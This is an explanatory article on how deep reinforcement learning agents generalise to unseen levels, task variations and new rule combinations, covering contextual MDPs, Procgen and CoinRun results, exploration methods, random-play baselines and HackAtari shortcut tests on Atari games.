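# How deep reinforcement learning agents generalise to unseen task variations and new combinations of rules

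## What it means for a trained agent to generalise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot arm. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action, and then receives a numerical reward and the next observation. It picks actions according to its policy, a function π(a|s) that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. An episode is one attempt at a task, from its start to success, failure or timeout, and the return is the total reward over that attempt. Most algorithms discount later rewards slightly, so the same reward counts for more if it comes sooner. Training changes the policy to increase the average return.

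In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes screen pixels or a grid of symbols as input. Training adjusts the network's weights, often over millions of episodes. The usual training algorithm in generalisation experiments is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which runs a batch of episodes with the current network, makes the actions that turned out better than expected more probable, and limits how much each update can change the policy.

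An agent can reach a very high return on a task by learning only that task, so a high return doesn't show that it can handle new ones. A test of generalisation therefore needs a collection of related tasks and a rule for dividing them into training and test tasks.

### Contexts and the generalisation gap

The standard way to describe a collection of task variations is the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process specifies an environment by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward function, and the distribution of starting states. The contextual version adds a context c, which the environment draws at the start of each episode and keeps fixed until the episode ends. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adopts a version in which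 the starting state, the dynamics, the reward and what the agent observes may all depend on c, and only the set of actions is always the same. In a game with computer-generated levels, c can be the seed number from which the generator builds the level.

The experimenter picks a training set of contexts, C_train, and a test set, C_test. In the strict set-up, which *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes, the two have no context in common and the agent gets no practice period on the test tasks. If J(π, C) stands for the average return of policy π over the contexts in C, the generalisation gap is

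GenGap(π) = J(π, C_train) − J(π, C_test)

Suppose the maximum score on a level is 10 points. An agent that averages 9.0 on its training levels and 6.5 on held-out levels has a generalisation gap of 2.5. A second agent that averages 6.4 and 6.0 has a gap of only 0.4, although it plays worse on both sets. A policy that presses buttons at random might average 1.0 on both sets, which would give it a gap of zero.

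Because of the random policy, Kirk and colleagues recommend judging agents first by test return, with the gap as a supplement. The gap also misleads when the held-out contexts happen to be easier or harder than the training ones. They still see a use for it, because benchmark games rarely resemble the setting where an agent will be deployed. Someone facing an unfamiliar setting might prefer the second agent, since its training score better predicts how it will perform there.

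For years, much of the field could not report a gap between training and test performance because it used the same environments for both. On the best-known benchmark, a set of Atari 2600 console games, researchers scored an agent on the same game it had trained on. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) described this practice as customary and noted that, as a result, reinforcement learning researchers seldom used supervised learning's standard remedies against memorisation, such as a penalty on large network weights. This was presumably because a remedy for overfitting has no visible benefit when the training and test sets are identical.

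Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, showed that an agent trained on one version of an Atari game can do poorly on slight variations of it. Atari cartridges came with alternative game modes, which the designers had added for human players. Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, for 50 million frames on the default mode of four games and then ran the finished policy on other modes. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a road, the agent scored 15.8 points on a mode with the same sprites but differently moving vehicles, while an agent trained directly on that mode scored 29.9. In a *Space Invaders* mode where the shields slide from side to side, the transferred agent scored 259 points and one trained there scored 754. DQN had evidently learned something narrower than "go up and avoid the cars",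 which would work in every mode of *Freeway*. Some of the comparisons are weak (in one *Freeway* mode even the agent trained on it scored zero), but in the other eight the transferred policy did worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) extended this kind of test to 17 Atari games, and the section on shortcuts discusses its results.

### What can vary, and how far

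Kirk and colleagues sorted 55 environments by which part of the decision process changes from one context to the next. In most of them, more than one part changes.

| What changes | Part of the decision process | Example | Environments, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | starting state | walls and enemies in new places | 42 |
| Appearance | observation function | new colours, another camera angle | 29 |
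| Goal | reward function | fetch the key, where before it was the ball | 20 |
| Dynamics | transition function | lower friction, faster cars | 19 |

Changing the rules, for instance so that two objects merge into a third when they touch, alters the dynamics, the reward or both. The counts partly reflect convenience, since it is easier to rearrange or repaint objects than to build a simulator with adjustable physics. Varying the goal adds another difficulty, because a single policy can succeed on every context only if the agent is told which goal applies or has a chance to find out.

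The distance between the test contexts and the training contexts matters as much as what varies. Kirk and colleagues give an example using friction and gravity. During training, either one can range from 0.5 to 1 while the other stays at 1. Testing at friction 0.7 and gravity 1 is interpolation, because the agent has trained on cases around it. At friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5, each value is familiar but the pair is new, which they call combinatorial interpolation. Testing at friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is extrapolation, because both values are outside the training range.

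Kirk and colleagues rank the kinds of generalisation roughly from easiest to hardest: new values between known ones on a numerical scale (interpolation), new combinations of known categories, numbers beyond the known range, and categories the agent has never met. Interpolation is easiest because nearby training cases have already pushed the network towards suitable actions. Outside the known range, the agent received no rewards during training for its actions, and Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect an ordinary policy to handle entirely unseen values correctly without some extra source of knowledge. Training on more contexts, or on a wider spread along the relevant axis, makes each kind of generalisation easier.

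Such distinctions are hard to test in environments that generate everything from a random seed, such as CoinRun and Procgen, which are covered in the next section. The experimenter can choose how many levels the agent trains on, but cannot easily hold out, say, every level with both lava and a moving platform. Testing new combinations requires an environment where the experimenter can set each factor separately.

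### New combinations of familiar parts

Compositional generalisation is success on unseen combinations of primitives, the basic units from which tasks are built, when each primitive did occur in training. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state the test conditions exactly. Let P be the set of primitives and R the set of ways to combine them, and let each task be one choice of primitives joined in one of those ways. Then a compositional test requires

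C_train ∩ C_test = ∅, P_test ⊆ P_train, R_test ⊆ R_train

No combination appears in both training and test, but every primitive in the test, and every way of combining primitives, also appears in training. The following toy case has three verbs, three objects and one way to combine them, "do this to that".

| | ball | box | key |
|---|---|---|---|
| **go to** | test | train | train |
| **pick up** | train | test | train |
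| **push** | train | train | test |

The agent practises six instructions. It has pushed the ball and the box, and it has gone to the key and picked it up, but it has never had to push the key. (A later section describes an experiment with the same logic on a 5 by 5 grid of colours and shapes.)

The choice of held-out cells matters. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed that a good split should keep the parts about equally common in training and test while making the combinations as different as possible. The diagonal above meets the first principle exactly, since each word occurs in a third of both the training and the test instructions. Suppose the held-out cells were "push the ball" and "push the box" instead. The formal conditions would still hold, but "push" would occur in every test instruction and only one of the seven training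 instructions, "push the key". A failure might then mean only that the agent had too little practice at pushing, or had no reason to learn to separate pushing from keys. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) reports a failure on a similar split, using images with two slots. The training images showed every figure in each slot, but only next to one fixed partner in the other. The model fitted those images almost perfectly but failed on the full range of pairs.

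Keysers and colleagues tested three network architectures of the time on questions about films and people, and found that accuracy fell as the combinations in the test questions differed more from those in training. Newer models have done better. On the hardest splits of the same dataset, Fu and Liu measured average accuracies of 79 and 81 per cent for two pretrained language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters after ordinary training on worked examples.

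Reward alone gives no reason to expect success on the diagonal, because a policy that carries out the six training instructions perfectly but does nothing when told to "push the key" earns the same training return as one that carries out all nine. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, prove a similar result for predictions about scenes with unseen combinations of objects. In their traffic example, a car brakes if any signal that controls it shows "walk" to pedestrians. Under an alternative rule, the car brakes if an odd number of its signals show "walk". As long as every car has at most one signal, the two rules fit the data equally well, however many scenes are collected. But if a car has two signals, both showing "walk", and nobody is crossing, the probability of braking is 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second. When an agent does handle a new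 combination, its success is therefore partly due to something besides the reward: the architecture of the network, the variety of its training tasks, or what it learned before reinforcement learning began.

People often use the same name for two related tests. One recombines known parts, which Kirk and colleagues, following earlier work on language, call systematicity. The other, which they call productivity, uses longer combinations than those in training, such as "push the key, then go to the ball" for an agent trained only on single instructions. *COGITAO* (2025), a set of visual puzzles, tests the two separately by giving a model trained on pairs of transformations either unseen pairs or chains of three. It also has separate tests that enlarge the grid or add objects. On SCAN, a dataset that turns short commands into action sequences, Fu and Liu's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on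 worked examples, got 69 per cent right when "turn left" appeared in new combinations but 12 per cent when the sequences were longer than in training.

A second related case is the unseen primitive, as when an agent that has never met a lamp is told to "push the lamp". *Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling* (2022) reserves the word "compositional" for new scenes made of known objects and treats unknown objects as a separate problem. The formal definition in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) requires that training and test share no combinations and follow the same generating rules, but not that each part occurs in training. Ejaz and Bareinboim observe that the related term "combinatorial generalisation" has no agreed definition either. Some authors use it for new pairings of features, such as blue squares after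 training on blue circles and red squares, while others use it for new sets of objects, such as three stacked blocks after training on two. Readers therefore need to know which combinations the experimenter held out to interpret a claim that an agent "generalises compositionally".

### One attempt or several

Zero-shot generalisation is performance on unseen contexts with no further training and no practice attempts. Kirk and colleagues still count it as zero-shot if the agent adjusts its behaviour within the single scored episode. For example, an agent with memory may detect that the floor is slippery and walk more carefully.

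Zero-shot success depends on whether the agent can tell what the task is. The instruction "push the key" contains that information. An agent trained only on tasks 1 to 46 can't work out what to do from an arbitrary label such as "task 47", and an agent placed in a game with an unstated goal has the same problem. In such cases, the fair test is to give the agent several attempts and measure whether it improves.

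Meta-reinforcement learning trains agents to adapt to new tasks. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) illustrates it with a robot cook. Every kitchen has a different layout, and learning each one from scratch would be slow and possibly dangerous. A robot that has trained in many kitchens can learn how to get to know a kitchen, so in a new one it only needs to look around efficiently and remember what it finds. Formally, the context is hidden from the agent, and training is divided into trials, each made up of several consecutive episodes of the same task. The task changes between trials. The experimenter chooses whether the early episodes of a trial count towards the agent's objective. If they don't, the agent can take more risks while exploring, but if every episode counts, it has to collect reward while it explores.

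The simplest method of this kind is RL², short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning". At each step a recurrent network, one with an internal state that serves as memory, receives the current state together with its previous action and the previous reward. The memory carries over from one episode to the next and resets only when a new task begins, and ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the return over the whole trial. Take an agent that starts at the centre of a circle with a goal hidden somewhere on the rim. In the first episode a well-trained agent travels along the rim until a reward arrives. In the second it heads straight for the spot. Its weights are the same in both episodes, and only the contents of its memory have changed. This is in-context adaptation. (Another family of methods does update the weights during the trial, starting from an initial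 network chosen to learn quickly.)

*METTA* (2026) still uses this set-up. It gives its agent one memory that works within an episode and another that gathers information across episodes, and trains the whole system with PPO over complete trials.

Meta-reinforcement learning has its own generalisation problem, because the agent acquires a way of learning fitted to the tasks it trained on. An agent that has only looked for goals on the rim of an area has no reason to search inside it. Beck and colleagues say the main drawback of RL² is that training on a narrow range of tasks may produce an agent that adapts quickly within that range but poorly outside it. They add that meta-training needs far more data than ordinary training, which is worthwhile only when new tasks come along often.

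## New levels of the same game: CoinRun and Procgen

Testing an agent on unseen levels requires a large supply of levels, and each Atari cartridge offered only a few modes. Cobbe and colleagues, at the AI company OpenAI, solved this with CoinRun, a platform game whose program builds each level from a seed number. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right, beyond pits, saws and pacing enemies. Touching an obstacle ends the episode, and the coin is the only reward. (The section on shortcuts covers what agents did when other researchers moved the coin.)

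Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents with PPO. Eight each had a fixed set of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level in every episode, about two million in all. Every agent trained for 256 million steps and then played unseen levels from the same generator. The experiment compared two convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. Nature-CNN, which comes from the original DQN work on Atari, has three convolutional layers, and IMPALA-CNN has more. The table gives the percentage of levels each network solved.

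| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, test | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 levels, both networks solved nearly every training level and failed a third of the new ones. Nature-CNN still had a gap of 12 points between its training and test scores at 4,000 levels, and a small one at 16,000. The gap narrowed partly because its training score fell by ten points as the set grew. IMPALA-CNN, the deeper network, kept its training score and had almost closed the gap by 4,000 levels. It was no better than Nature-CNN at 100 levels, though, so it seems to need some variety in the training set before its extra capacity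 helps. A still larger version, with five blocks of layers instead of three and twice as many filters, did better again, but the gains shrank beyond that size.

Next, Cobbe and colleagues fixed the training set at 500 levels, where IMPALA-CNN has a gap of 19 points, and tried the standard remedies for overfitting. All of them raised the test score:

- Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, worked best at a strength of 10⁻⁴.
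- Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units during training. The best share was 10 per cent, but dropout helped less than weight decay and needed longer training.
- Batch normalisation rescales the output of each layer by the mean and spread of the current batch.
- Data augmentation, in this case, covered random parts of the screen with randomly coloured rectangles.

Combining weight decay, batch normalisation and augmentation worked only slightly better than using one of them, so they may all address the same weakness. Adding randomness to the agent's behaviour during training helped more than any of these methods. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones worked about as well as raising PPO's bonus for unpredictable choices.

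Agents overfitted more in some other games than in CoinRun. In a maze game where the agent saw only the nearby cells and needed memory, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92 per cent of those and 68 per cent of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, they solved 99 and 87 per cent, and the gap closed only at 128,000. In a harder platform game with many coins, the training score fell from 14.0 at 100 levels to 10.4 at 1,600, then rose to 15.2 at about 410,000. In supervised learning, by contrast, the training score usually gets worse as the training set grows. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise in the platform game to a natural curriculum, because a large set contains more easy levels, where agents learn skills that also work on hard ones.

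### Sixteen games

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a common test made up of 16 games, the first of which was CoinRun. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese. In Heist, a thief collects coloured keys to open the locks around a gem. In Miner, the player digs for diamonds under falling boulders, and in BigFish, the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. The seed determines a level's layout and usually its look. All the games have the same 15 actions and a screen of 64 by 64 pixels.

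The standard test has a hard setting, in which agents train on 500 levels for 200 million steps, and an easy setting, in which they train on 200 levels for 25 million steps. The easy setting takes about an eighth of the computation, and the experiments in the rest of this section use it unless otherwise noted.

With PPO on the hard setting, agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. Network size mattered here too. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train, while giving the IMPALA network two or four times as many filters per layer made it learn faster and do better on new levels.

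Another experiment imitated the way Atari games present their levels. Agents always started on the same first level and moved on to the same second level if they completed it. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, and their training scores rose steadily. But when Cobbe and colleagues put the levels in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

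### Uncertainty about which game it is

Image classifiers also overfit, and more data and a better network can reduce this. Ghosh (2021) argues in *Why generalization in RL is difficult* that reinforcement learning has an additional problem. The article uses a guessing game to explain Ghosh's work with Jad Rahme, Sergey Levine and others.

In each episode the agent sees an image and has to guess the image's label. It loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing on the same image until it is right. On the training images the best policy is to give the right label at once, so training produces an agent that always gives the label it ranks highest. On a new image that label may be wrong, and then the agent repeats it forever.

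Suppose that, for some new image, the evidence from training supports a belief of 0.5 in "coat", 0.3 in "shirt" and 0.2 in "dress". Three policies give very different results:

- Repeating "coat" succeeds half the time. If the episode stops after 20 guesses, the average score is 0.5 × (−20) = −10.
- Trying the labels in order of belief always succeeds. It takes 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.7 guesses on average, for a score of −0.7.
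- Drawing each guess at random in proportion to the beliefs, without remembering earlier guesses, takes 1/0.5 guesses on average if the label is "coat", 1/0.3 if it is "shirt" and 1/0.2 if it is "dress". Weighted by the beliefs, that comes to 3 guesses and a score of about −2.

All three policies use the same beliefs. The third is clumsy, but far better than the first. Training doesn't favour the second or third, because an agent that has learned all the training labels never needs a second guess.

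Ghosh's general claim is that a limited training set D is consistent with many environments M, which agree on the training levels and differ elsewhere. A new episode is then like being dropped into one of these environments without knowing which. The best policy for generalisation maximises

E over M ~ P(M | D) of J(π, M)

where P(M | D) is the probability of each environment given the training data, J is again the average return, and π may depend on everything the agent has observed so far in the episode. A decision problem with a relevant fact hidden from the agent is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Since this one arises from the agent's lack of knowledge, Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP. It exists even in a game like Maze, where the whole level is on the screen, because the agent doesn't know the right response to that screen.

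The theory predicts that an agent can fail in a new maze by repeatedly walking into the same wall, because the screen looks the same after each collision. A better agent would learn from the first collision that the way is blocked and try another direction.

Nobody can calculate P(M | D) for a deep network playing Procgen. Ghosh and colleagues approximated it with an algorithm called LEEP, which trains several policies on different subsets of the training levels and effectively acts at random where they disagree. They report that LEEP beat PPO in four Procgen games. But we can't work out from the theory how much of the usual gap between training and test scores comes from this kind of uncertainty. In CoinRun, switching to a different network raised the test score by ten points with 500 training levels, without any change in how the agent handles uncertainty.

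### Exploring more during training

An agent can also reduce its uncertainty before the test. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) show this in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, using a 5-by-5 grid. During training the agent starts in one corner, with the goal at the other end of the same side. In the test it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. The task needs no neural network, so the agent uses Q-learning with a table of the expected return from each action on each square.

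One version picks the best-looking action most of the time and a random one otherwise. The other adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried, choosing the action a that maximises

Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a))

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) counts how often the agent has taken a on square s, and c sets the size of the bonus. Both soon learned the training route. From the new corner, the first version often did badly and varied widely over 100 runs, while the second reliably found the best route. It had already visited squares that were useless for the training task.

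For Procgen, Jiang and colleagues replaced the counts with an ensemble of networks, in a method called EDE. Each network predicts a distribution of possible returns. Disagreement among the networks reflects uncertainty that more practice can remove, while the spread within the predicted distribution reflects chance, or the fact that two levels can look alike but give different rewards. EDE explores only where the networks disagree. Its median score on unseen levels was almost three times that of the same kind of agent without these changes. Exploring based on both kinds of uncertainty did significantly worse.

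The grid example is a special case, because the agent could have walked to the test corner during training. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* calls a state reachable if some sequence of actions in the training tasks can lead to it. If every test state is reachable, an agent that has learned the right action in all reachable states will perform perfectly. But it might have memorised the action for each state, so Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, question whether "generalisation" is the right word. A new Procgen maze is unreachable, because the agent's actions can't change the walls of the training mazes.

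Exploration also helps with unreachable states, though it is less obvious why. The 2023 study trained DQN agents on 40 starting positions in a world of four rooms. One test set changed only the agent's starting position and direction, so its states were reachable. The other also moved the doorways to arrangements the agent had never seen. Agents that took random actions for longer during training scored better on both sets, with little change in their training score.

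Weltevrede and colleagues explain this with a cross-shaped grid whose goal is at the centre. Each of the four training tasks has its own background colour and starts the agent at the end of a different arm. Along the best routes, the colour always predicts the correct move, such as "down" on one background and "left" on another. An agent that trains mostly on those routes can learn to choose moves by colour and ignore its position, which fails when the background is new. If it also explores the other arms, it sees each colour with every move, so colour alone no longer predicts the correct one. In effect, exploration works like data augmentation, except that the altered images come from the environment.

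Their method, Explore-Go, starts each training episode with a random number of purely exploratory steps, then lets PPO take over from wherever the agent ends up. PPO learns only from the steps after it takes over. On the cross, agents trained this way coped with new background colours, while agents trained with ordinary PPO didn't. Weltevrede and colleagues also report improvements on Procgen. The argument for the method holds only if exploration can break the misleading pattern, which here means reaching states where the colour doesn't predict the right move.

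### Exploring during the test

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, return to the idea from the epistemic POMDP that an agent should gather information in the new level itself. They first object to methods that only teach the network to ignore appearances. If the walls and cheese in Maze are invisible, the screen contains no misleading details, but an agent with memory can still memorise the training mazes by recognising each one from where it bumps into things. When they trained such an agent on 128 mazes, it solved 85 per cent of them but did about as well as a random policy on new ones.

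Exploration turns out to be harder to memorise. They trained an agent with no reward from the game, only a bonus at each step of

r = log ‖s − s′‖

where s is the current screen, shrunk to lower resolution, and s′ is a near match among the earlier screens in the episode. The bonus is large when the agent sees something unlike anything so far, so the agent learns to visit as much of the level as it can. With 200 training levels of Maze, this agent's gap between training and test was 1.7 per cent, against 38.8 per cent for an agent trained on the game's own reward. In Jumper, another game of finding a way through a level, the figures were 8.5 and 27.5. A possible reason is that a reward can teach one fixed route for each level, while "go where you haven't been" is much the same rule in all of them.

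An agent that only explores doesn't collect the cheese, so the ExpGen method combines it with ten ordinary agents. If enough of the ten choose the same action, ExpGen takes it. Otherwise, the exploring agent acts for a random number of steps, which usually leads somewhere new, where the ten may agree again.

Other methods of the period started from a different diagnosis. PPO trains a value function, which predicts the return from the current state, alongside the policy, and the two usually share most of a network. Roberta Raileanu and Rob Fergus pointed out in 2021 that two levels can show the same picture and have different values, for example because one is longer. To predict the return accurately, the network must recognise the individual level, and that knowledge then leaks into the policy. Their algorithm IDAAC separates the two and discourages the policy's network from encoding such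 details. Another algorithm, PPG, separates the training of the two in a different way. (Prioritised level replay, which chooses the levels to practise on, comes up in the section on XLand.)

The table gives scores on unseen levels for six of the games. The first and last columns show the benchmark's reference scores, and the rest come from Zisselman and colleagues. The "blind" policy was trained with the screen blanked out. ExpGen here uses PPO for its ten ordinary agents.

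| Game | Blind | PPO | LEEP | PPG | IDAAC | ExpGen | Top of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 10 |
| Heist | 3.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 10 |
| Miner | 1.5 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 7.4 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 13 |
| BigFish | 1 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 40 |
| StarPilot | 2.5 | 24.9 | 3.2 | 47.2 | 37.0 | 31.0 | 64 |
| Dodgeball | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 19 |

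Neither diagnosis covers all the games. In Maze and Heist, where the agent must find a route through an unfamiliar layout, exploring during the test made a large difference and separating the value function made almost none. In BigFish, separation made a large difference and exploration almost none. StarPilot, a shooting game, also gained more from separation. When ExpGen used IDAAC agents instead of PPO agents, it kept most of both advantages (7.8 in Maze, 18.5 in BigFish) and had the best overall results in 2023. Every method scored near the bottom of the scale in Dodgeball.

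LEEP's very low scores in Miner and StarPilot suggest that random actions are a poor way to explore in games where a wrong move is fatal. Zisselman and colleagues raise a similar concern about using their own method in any setting where mistakes are dangerous, and propose adding a check to rule out actions the ensemble predicts would be harmful.

### How much better than chance?

In Heist, ordinary PPO scored lower on unseen levels than a policy that couldn't see the screen. The generalisation gap alone would not show this. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, proposes also reporting the score of a policy that presses buttons at random on the same levels, which takes minutes to measure.

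Keshari trained PPO on 200 levels of eight Procgen games for 8 million steps, with six runs per game, and tested it on 100 held-out levels. Each trained network played both by drawing actions according to the policy's probabilities ("sampled") and by always taking the most probable action ("greedy"). The table shows the average scores on held-out levels.

| Game | Random | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
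| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the sampled policy scored 5.1 times as much as random play, while the greedy version of the same network did worse than random in all six runs. Someone who tested only greedy play would have concluded that the agent had learned nothing useful for new levels. In FruitBot, greedy play scored higher than the sampled policy in all six runs, so no fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other.

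Miner seems to repeat the pattern of the guessing game, where a greedy agent that makes a mistake keeps making it, while one that samples its actions eventually does something else. But there is another possible explanation, because some of Procgen's 15 actions are equivalent. In Miner, three of them move left. If each had a probability of 0.15 and digging down had 0.25, greedy play would dig down, even though the total probability of moving left was 0.45. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. The score didn't recover (0.47 in Miner and 0.08 in Heist), which favours the explanation that the agent gets stuck but doesn't prove it, because Keshari's correction missed actions that are equivalent only in certain situations.

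Duplicate actions also distort a common test of whether training has finished, in which an even spread of probability across actions suggests that the policy is still undecided. In these games, between 32 and 66 per cent of the measured spread was over actions that did the same thing.

Heist gives 10 points for reaching the gem and nothing otherwise, so the sampled policy finished about 29 per cent of the held-out levels and random play about 32 per cent. Keshari then trained for 25 million steps. The score on training levels rose to 6.94, well above random play's 3.54, but the held-out score was 3.00, still no better than chance. The gap between training and held-out scores had grown from 1.54 to 3.94, and all of the measurable improvement was on levels the agent had practised. Heist can be learned from 200 levels, since ExpGen scored 7.4 by finishing about 74 per cent of new ones, but ordinary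 PPO doesn't reach that level of performance by training for longer.

The random score also matters when comparing networks. Keshari tried a variant of IMPALA-CNN that combines coarse and fine image features. After 25 million steps in Heist, its generalisation gap was 1.06 points smaller than the standard network's, a statistically clear difference. This is weak evidence of better generalisation, because neither network did clearly better than chance on the held-out levels.

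Newer network designs need the same check, including Impoola, a 2025 design by Raphael Trumpp and colleagues that Keshari didn't test. The standard IMPALA network ends with an 8 by 8 grid of positions for each of 32 filters. It connects all 2,048 numbers to a layer of 256 units, which uses about 524,000 of the network's 622,000 weights. Impoola averages each filter's output over the whole image before this layer. That removes most of those weights and plausibly much of the room for memorising where things were in each training level.

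Keshari also read the published code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven of them test on held-out levels, and all eleven use sampled play for agents of PPO's type, which is the better of the two methods for an undecided policy. In nine of these, the testing code inherits this setting rather than choosing it explicitly. The random choice of test levels can also affect the result. When the two networks' held-out scores in Heist were compared on three different draws of levels, the p-values ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so a researcher with a single draw could have reported either a significant difference or none.

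These results come from one algorithm on half of the Procgen games, with a small training budget. At 8 million steps the agents were weaker than properly trained ones, and their average held-out score was 19 per cent of the way from the blind policy to the top of the scale. Training length was not the only difference between the runs, because the longer ones used 256 parallel copies of the game and the shorter ones used 16. Beating random play is also an easy test. The Dodgeball agent passes it with a score of 1.09, which is below the blind policy's 1.5. The finding about Heist probably holds more widely, because the original benchmark's curve for held-out levels of that game ends at around 2.

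Some of the weak scores may have little to do with generalisation. Michael Beukman and colleagues, in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026), found that PPO often stops improving before it has solved the task it is training on, and that running many more copies of the game in parallel can make it improve again. Keshari accepts that using only 16 copies in the shorter runs may have left those policies less decided than they could have been. In BossFight, for example, the sampled policy averaged only 1.70 out of 13 on its own training levels, so its small gap of 0.34 mostly reflects how little it had learned.

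## Simplified Atari games and a moved coin: agents that learned shortcuts

Procgen builds its training and test levels with the same generator, so any feature the generator gives every level appears in both sets. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that just runs right can score as well on held-out levels as one that looks for the coin. The coin's position is a possible shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts reward in training but is not what the task requires. To find out whether an agent depends on such a cue, experimenters have to change the game so that the cue no longer predicts reward.

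### Editing a game's memory

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so researchers can't easily rewrite the rules. They can still change a game while it runs, because the console keeps values such as positions and speeds in a small working memory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* introduced HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variants of over 33 games, made by overwriting chosen memory cells during play.

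In *Pong*, the player and a computer-controlled opponent hit a ball back and forth. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. HackAtari's LazyEnemy variant breaks this link by keeping the opponent still until the agent has hit the ball. The variant reads the ball's horizontal speed from the game's memory and, while that speed is positive, meaning the ball is travelling towards the agent, keeps writing the opponent's previous height back into memory.

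Returning the ball is no harder in LazyEnemy than in the original game, and the first player to 21 points still wins. A PPO agent that won the original by 18 points lost LazyEnemy by 15, and a DQN agent went from winning by 19 to losing by 15. These agents had evidently used the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball was. A map of the screen areas that influence PPO's choices doesn't reveal this, because it highlights the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a competent player.

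In *Freeway*, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. In a variant where all the cars stand still, DQN fell from 27 crossings on the original game to 0, and PPO fell from 31 to about 8. But on another variant with stationary cars, labelled "edge", PPO scored 39, which is better than its score on the original game. IMPALA, the algorithm that the IMPALA-CNN network is named after, did the reverse, scoring 35 on the first variant and 11 on "edge". PPO and IMPALA had similar scores on the original game, but they must have learned different things about it.

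### Why make a game easier?

An agent may score less on a harder variant only because of the extra difficulty, since a good player would also score less. Testing the agent on an easier variant rules out this explanation. An agent that wins at *Pong* by watching the ball should do at least as well against an opponent that stands still.

HackAtari defines a simplification as a change to a game that leaves human scores the same or raises them, so its argument depends on its human study.

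A lower score on an easier variant shows that the policy relied on something that changed, but it doesn't identify the cue. The evidence for a particular shortcut is good in *Pong*, because earlier work had found that hiding the opponent also lowers agents' scores. The evidence is weaker in *Freeway*, because the network had never been trained on images of ten lanes of stationary traffic and might fail on such unfamiliar input without having relied on any single cue.

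Some of the changes also remove a source of points. In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey while monkeys punch her and throw coconuts. She scores by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. Without monkeys and coconuts, PPO's score fell from 13,525 points to 0, because it had earned its points by fighting and never learned to climb to the joey. PPO failed to learn what the designers had in mind partly because the game rewarded punching.

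### Results for agents and people

The main comparison covers 17 games with about 30 variants and six algorithms that learn from pixels: PPO, IMPALA, DQN and three related to DQN. Each agent trained on the original game for 200 million frames, about 39 days of play at the console's normal speed. It then played each version for 30 episodes with its weights fixed.

In the human study, each volunteer played one of 15 games. They practised on the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played two scored 15-minute periods, one on the original and one on a variant. The paper gives 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. According to its appendix, 160 people finished and 128 remained after exclusions, so 128 is probably correct.

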